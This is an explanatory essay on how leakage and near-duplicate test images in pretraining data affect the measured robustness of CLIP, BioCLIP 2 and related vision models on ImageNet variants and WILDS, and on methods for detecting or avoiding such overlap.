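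Copies and near-copies of test images in the pretraining data are leakage, because a model can do well on those test images by memorizing them, which won't help with images from a new camera. Other images of the same kind are ordinary training data, and an ecologist benefits from a model trained on them. But they make the test less out-of-distribution, so a good score is weaker evidence that the model can handle kinds of images it has never trained on.

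### How to find copies

An exact hash such as MD5 turns a file into a short code. Identical files get identical codes, which makes it quick to compare hundreds of millions of images. But changing one pixel, or resaving the image with different compression, produces a different code.

A perceptual hash such as PDQ encodes the coarse pattern of an image, so a resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same code. It can fail to match heavily cropped copies and can wrongly match different images that share a layout. Gu and colleagues, who used PDQ for BioCLIP 2, consider it unreliable for museum specimens.

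A third method compares the feature vectors that a network computes for the images. Radford and colleagues first tried CLIP's own features, but these gave almost perfect similarity scores to different flowers of the same species. This approach also missed real copies, because two versions of a picture with fur or stripes could have quite different features if different software had resized them. Radford and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to match images with altered copies of themselves. It was nearly perfect on that task, but they could not check how many copies it missed among 400 million images.

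None of these methods uses records of where an image came from. For field data, comparing camera numbers, patient numbers or coordinates would often be a better check, because two frames from one camera can look different and still show the same scenery.

### How much did copies help CLIP?

Radford and colleagues split each of 35 test sets into images with a detected copy in CLIP's training data and "clean" images without one. If $q$ is the share of test images with a copy, the inflation of the overall score is

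$$\text{acc}_{\text{all}}-\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}=q\,(\text{acc}_{\text{overlap}}-\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

The median $q$ was 2.2%. At that level, even a 20-point advantage on the copied images would add only 0.4 points to the score. The largest inflation found was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset where $q$ was 12.1%, which implies that CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on the copied images. On Country211, a test of recognizing the country where a photograph was taken, $q$ was 21.5% but the inflation was only 0.2 points. The captions of the copied photographs often did not mention the location, so the model learned little about the answer from the copies.

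The copied images can also be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the supposed copies were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on them was about 20 points lower. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticizes the analysis for assuming that copied images are otherwise like the rest of the test set, and proposes removing similar images before testing. This is close to how Radford and colleagues already computed their clean score, and removing images can also change the test's difficulty.

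Even a small overlap can inflate macro F1, because rare classes count as much as common ones. Suppose ten rare species in iWildCam have five test images each, and leaked copies raise their F1 scores from 0 to 50%. Those 50 images are about 0.1% of the OOD test set, but they would raise the macro F1 over 182 classes by 2.7 points, which is larger than the gap between many of the fine-tuning methods.

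### Captions or images?

Copies of test images in CLIP's training data explain little of its accuracy, but the training data could still explain its robustness in other ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's high effective robustness on variants of ImageNet: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

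To isolate the effect of captions, researchers in one study found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained CLIP models on these texts and ordinary classifiers on the class labels of the same pictures. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both groups had roughly the same accuracy on most of the shifted test sets, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

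A second experiment removed most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP is robust. Fang and colleagues took a network pretrained on the 15 million YFCC pictures without their captions and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. Its effective robustness was also similar.

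Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. Some prompts seemed to increase it, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Earlier work had shown that training on fewer images of the same kind leaves effective robustness unchanged. The main cause is therefore the kinds of images used in training. Captions help indirectly by letting developers train on varied web images that nobody has labelled.

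More varied pretraining data does not always make models more robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six image-text datasets and found that models trained on a combination of them were less robust than models trained on the best one alone.

### Removing similar images and retraining

Fang and colleagues did not establish why web images help. The images may teach models more general features, or they may include pictures much like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

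About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes, had a near-copy in LAION-400M, compared with only 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-copies, but only 35% of the sketches least like anything in its training data. That difference alone does not prove that copies help, since common objects drawn in a typical way are probably both easier to recognize and more frequent on the web.

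So they removed images and trained CLIP again. Their starting point was a version of LAION with internal duplicates removed, about 200 million pairs, plus the ImageNet training set. With $s$ for the cosine similarity of two images' CLIP vectors, they removed a LAION image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

After this step, no remaining LAION image is closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image is. For example, if a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet training image, the step removes every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6, whether or not it is a copy.

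| Test set | LAION images removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 (re-created test set) | 0.27 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |

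An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy should score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's lead over such a model was therefore about 36 points before the removal and 31 points after it. Highly similar images, including copies, explain roughly 15% of the lead on this test set.

### Training on photographs alone

The removal left many sketches of other objects in the training data. If a test image showed a sketched dog, similar dog sketches were gone, but sketches of cats and chairs could remain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) checked the most heavily pruned dataset from the earlier experiment and found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions (sketches, paintings and other graphics).

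This time they removed the whole category. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection. They set the classifiers so that 98% of the images assigned as natural or rendition were correct, which meant discarding many usable images. That left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two categories.

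They then trained the same CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on different mixtures of equal size.

| 57 million training images | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images stayed about the same. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs do not seem to remove it. Training on the random sample restored nearly all the accuracy, although the sample contained only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million clear renditions, along with many ambiguous images.

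The two experiments are consistent with each other. Near-copies of the test sketches in the pretraining data raise CLIP's accuracy by a few points, and having any sketches and artwork in that data raises it much more. CLIP's accuracy on renditions is real and useful, but most of it comes from training on renditions.

### What carries over to WILDS

A model's performance probably still depends on the kinds of images in its training data. Radford and colleagues report that handwritten digits were almost absent from CLIP's training data, and that zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of them correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier on raw pixels did. CLIP's zero-shot scores are also weak on camera-trap, satellite and tissue images, which are scarce on the web.

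Leakage also can't have inflated those weak zero-shot scores by much, since the macro F1 on new cameras is only 15.5. But leaked images without useful captions could still have improved the features that fine-tuning starts from, and a zero-shot score would not measure that improvement.

The effects of overlap measured on the ImageNet variants do not carry over to WILDS. Those variants differ from ImageNet mainly in style or in how people chose and took the pictures, while WILDS changes the camera, the hospital or the year. ImageNet pictures also come from the web, where people copy them one at a time, whereas adding a scientific archive to a training set may bring in thousands of frames from the same camera at once.

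Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their 2024 findings to hold for other kinds of images but did not test this. Someone could test it for camera traps by training a classifier to find all the camera-trap pictures in a web collection, removing them and retraining CLIP. That would be much harder for FMoW, because a satellite image from 2017 may not look different from one taken in 2012.

### Measuring robustness against two reference sets

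The baseline that Shi and colleagues use to compare models with different training data takes a model's accuracies $x$ and $y$ on two reference test sets, one for each source of training data. The predicted OOD accuracy $\beta$ satisfies

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b$$

and effective robustness is the actual OOD accuracy minus $\beta$. They fit $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ to models trained on either source and on mixtures of both.

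In an invented example, an ImageNet classifier scores 70% on ImageNet images and 30% on web images, while a CLIP model scores 40% and 60%. Both score 38% on the shifted test set. A baseline that uses only ImageNet accuracy, with a slope of 1 on the logit scale and a line through the classifier's scores, predicts 15% for CLIP. CLIP scores 23 points above that prediction, so it appears more robust than the classifier. A baseline that uses accuracy on both ImageNet and web images, with weights of 0.5 each and $b=-0.5$, predicts 38% for both models, so neither appears more robust than expected.

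Shi and colleagues built a reference set for LAION by holding out pictures whose captions matched ImageNet class names. The table gives the average effective robustness of CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION pairs.

| OOD test set | ImageNet as the only reference (points) | ImageNet and LAION (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
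| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |

For ImageNet-R, the baseline went from explaining 22% of the variation in OOD accuracy to explaining 98%. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers once the comparison accounts for both kinds of training data.

The conclusion depends on what counts as in-distribution. LAION contains many renditions, so a reference set drawn from it probably contains some too. Good performance on artwork would then raise both the reference score and the out-of-distribution score, and would no longer count as robustness under this method. That is reasonable if robustness means handling unfamiliar kinds of images. For a user who only needs sketches classified correctly, CLIP is still the better choice if its accuracy is higher.

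To use this method on iWildCam, researchers would need a second test set of web photographs showing the same species, and many models trained on web images, camera-trap images and mixtures of the two. They would also need to know each model's training data, which rules out OpenAI's CLIP. Shi and colleagues are unsure how to apply the method to WiSE-FT, because its averaged weights do not correspond to a clear training distribution.

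### Did BioCLIP 2 train on the test cameras?

Overlap is a more direct problem for specialized models, because their developers deliberately collect the kinds of images that appear in the tests. BioCLIP 2's pretraining data includes 617,800 camera-trap images, and its tests include five camera-trap collections.

Gu and colleagues used exact hashes and a perceptual hash, PDQ, to remove test images from the training data. They treated a training image as a copy if its PDQ hash was within a distance of 10 of a test image's. But they ran PDQ only on volunteers' photographs and on Flickr pictures from the Encyclopedia of Life. They checked the camera-trap images only with exact hashes, so a recompressed copy of a test image could have stayed in the training data.

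A different frame from the same camera would also pass that check. Gu and colleagues describe no step that excludes images by camera, site or project. They dropped camera-trap records with more than 15 images because the label often applied to only some of the pictures, and this would have removed many long sequences. But it is unknown whether any training images came from the cameras in the five test collections.

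Some evidence suggests the effect is not large. With five labelled examples per species, BioCLIP 2 only ties with DINOv2, a general model trained without species names. If BioCLIP 2 had trained on images from the test cameras, it should have done better than that. Its zero-shot score is harder to judge, because training on images from those cameras labelled with species names would help most in that setting. Where the test collections publish coordinates and dates, comparing them with those in the training records could settle the question.

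### Satellite images and tissue slides

FMoW is a common pretraining set for satellite models, including SatMAE, a 2022 model that learns by reconstruction. The original FMoW training set is not limited to the early years, so pretraining on it can include images from the period WILDS reserves for testing. Even if none of them are test images, the later years are no longer new to the model.

SatMAE's pretraining does not use the class labels, so this overlap is a milder problem than training a classifier on the test period. The extended version of WILDS supplies unlabelled images for adaptation, but a model that has used such images should be compared with others that also used them. The same caution applies to Kumar and colleagues' FMoW test, because their network was pretrained on FMoW images that may have included some from the test continents.

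Hashes are also a poor safeguard against overlap with FMoW, which often has several images of one place taken at different times. A mall photographed in 2010 and again in 2017 will have different hashes. Developers could instead exclude whole locations by their coordinates.

In pathology, public slide archives supply both pretraining and test data. Removing the test patches from the pretraining data is not enough if other patches from the same slides remain, since they share the patient, the stain and the scanner. A strict check would exclude all of the test patients' slides from pretraining, and a test of robustness to new hospitals would exclude all slides from the test hospitals.

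The original WILDS experiments give a rough idea of how much such data can help. One labelled slide from the test hospital added 12 points on Camelyon17, and later training images added 16 on FMoW. Unlabelled pretraining images would probably help less, and may not help at all. The blood-cell model DinoBloom-L ranked only tenth of 15 on a collection that was in its pretraining data.

### Models with undisclosed training data

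Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial multimodal language models, so they have to look for signs of memorization in the models' behaviour. One test relies on the order of a published question set: a model that has memorized the file should assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in shuffled orders.

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied this test to four models and three sets of questions about medical images. Two of the 12 combinations gave a significant result. The one on PathVQA was probably a false positive, because that benchmark groups its questions by source slide, so its published order is easier to predict even without contamination. The other, on SLAKE, held up in further checks. The test can detect a memorized list of questions, but it cannot show whether a model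 trained on the images without the questions.

Audits of the largest commercial models are even less conclusive. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tested a method that separated training texts from other texts well on small open models whose training data is public. For commercial models, it compared older texts with texts published after 2025. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were unreliable, and for three other models the method did not clearly separate texts they had probably trained on from the newer ones. The audit covered only text, so it does not show whether these models trained on camera-trap or tissue images.

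This uncertainty makes it hard to explain why GPT-4o scored 77% on Camelyon17 without examples, a few months after GPT-4V scored no better than chance. The newer model may have been better at interpreting unfamiliar images, or its training data may have included more tissue images, perhaps even patches from the public dataset.

Testing on new images avoids much of this problem. Radford and colleagues could be sure that CLIP had not trained on ObjectNet because ObjectNet's images were newer than CLIP's training data. Camera traps produce new photographs every day, so an ecologist can label a few hundred that were taken after a model's release by a camera whose pictures have never been online. The model then cannot have trained on copies of the test images or on earlier frames from the same camera.
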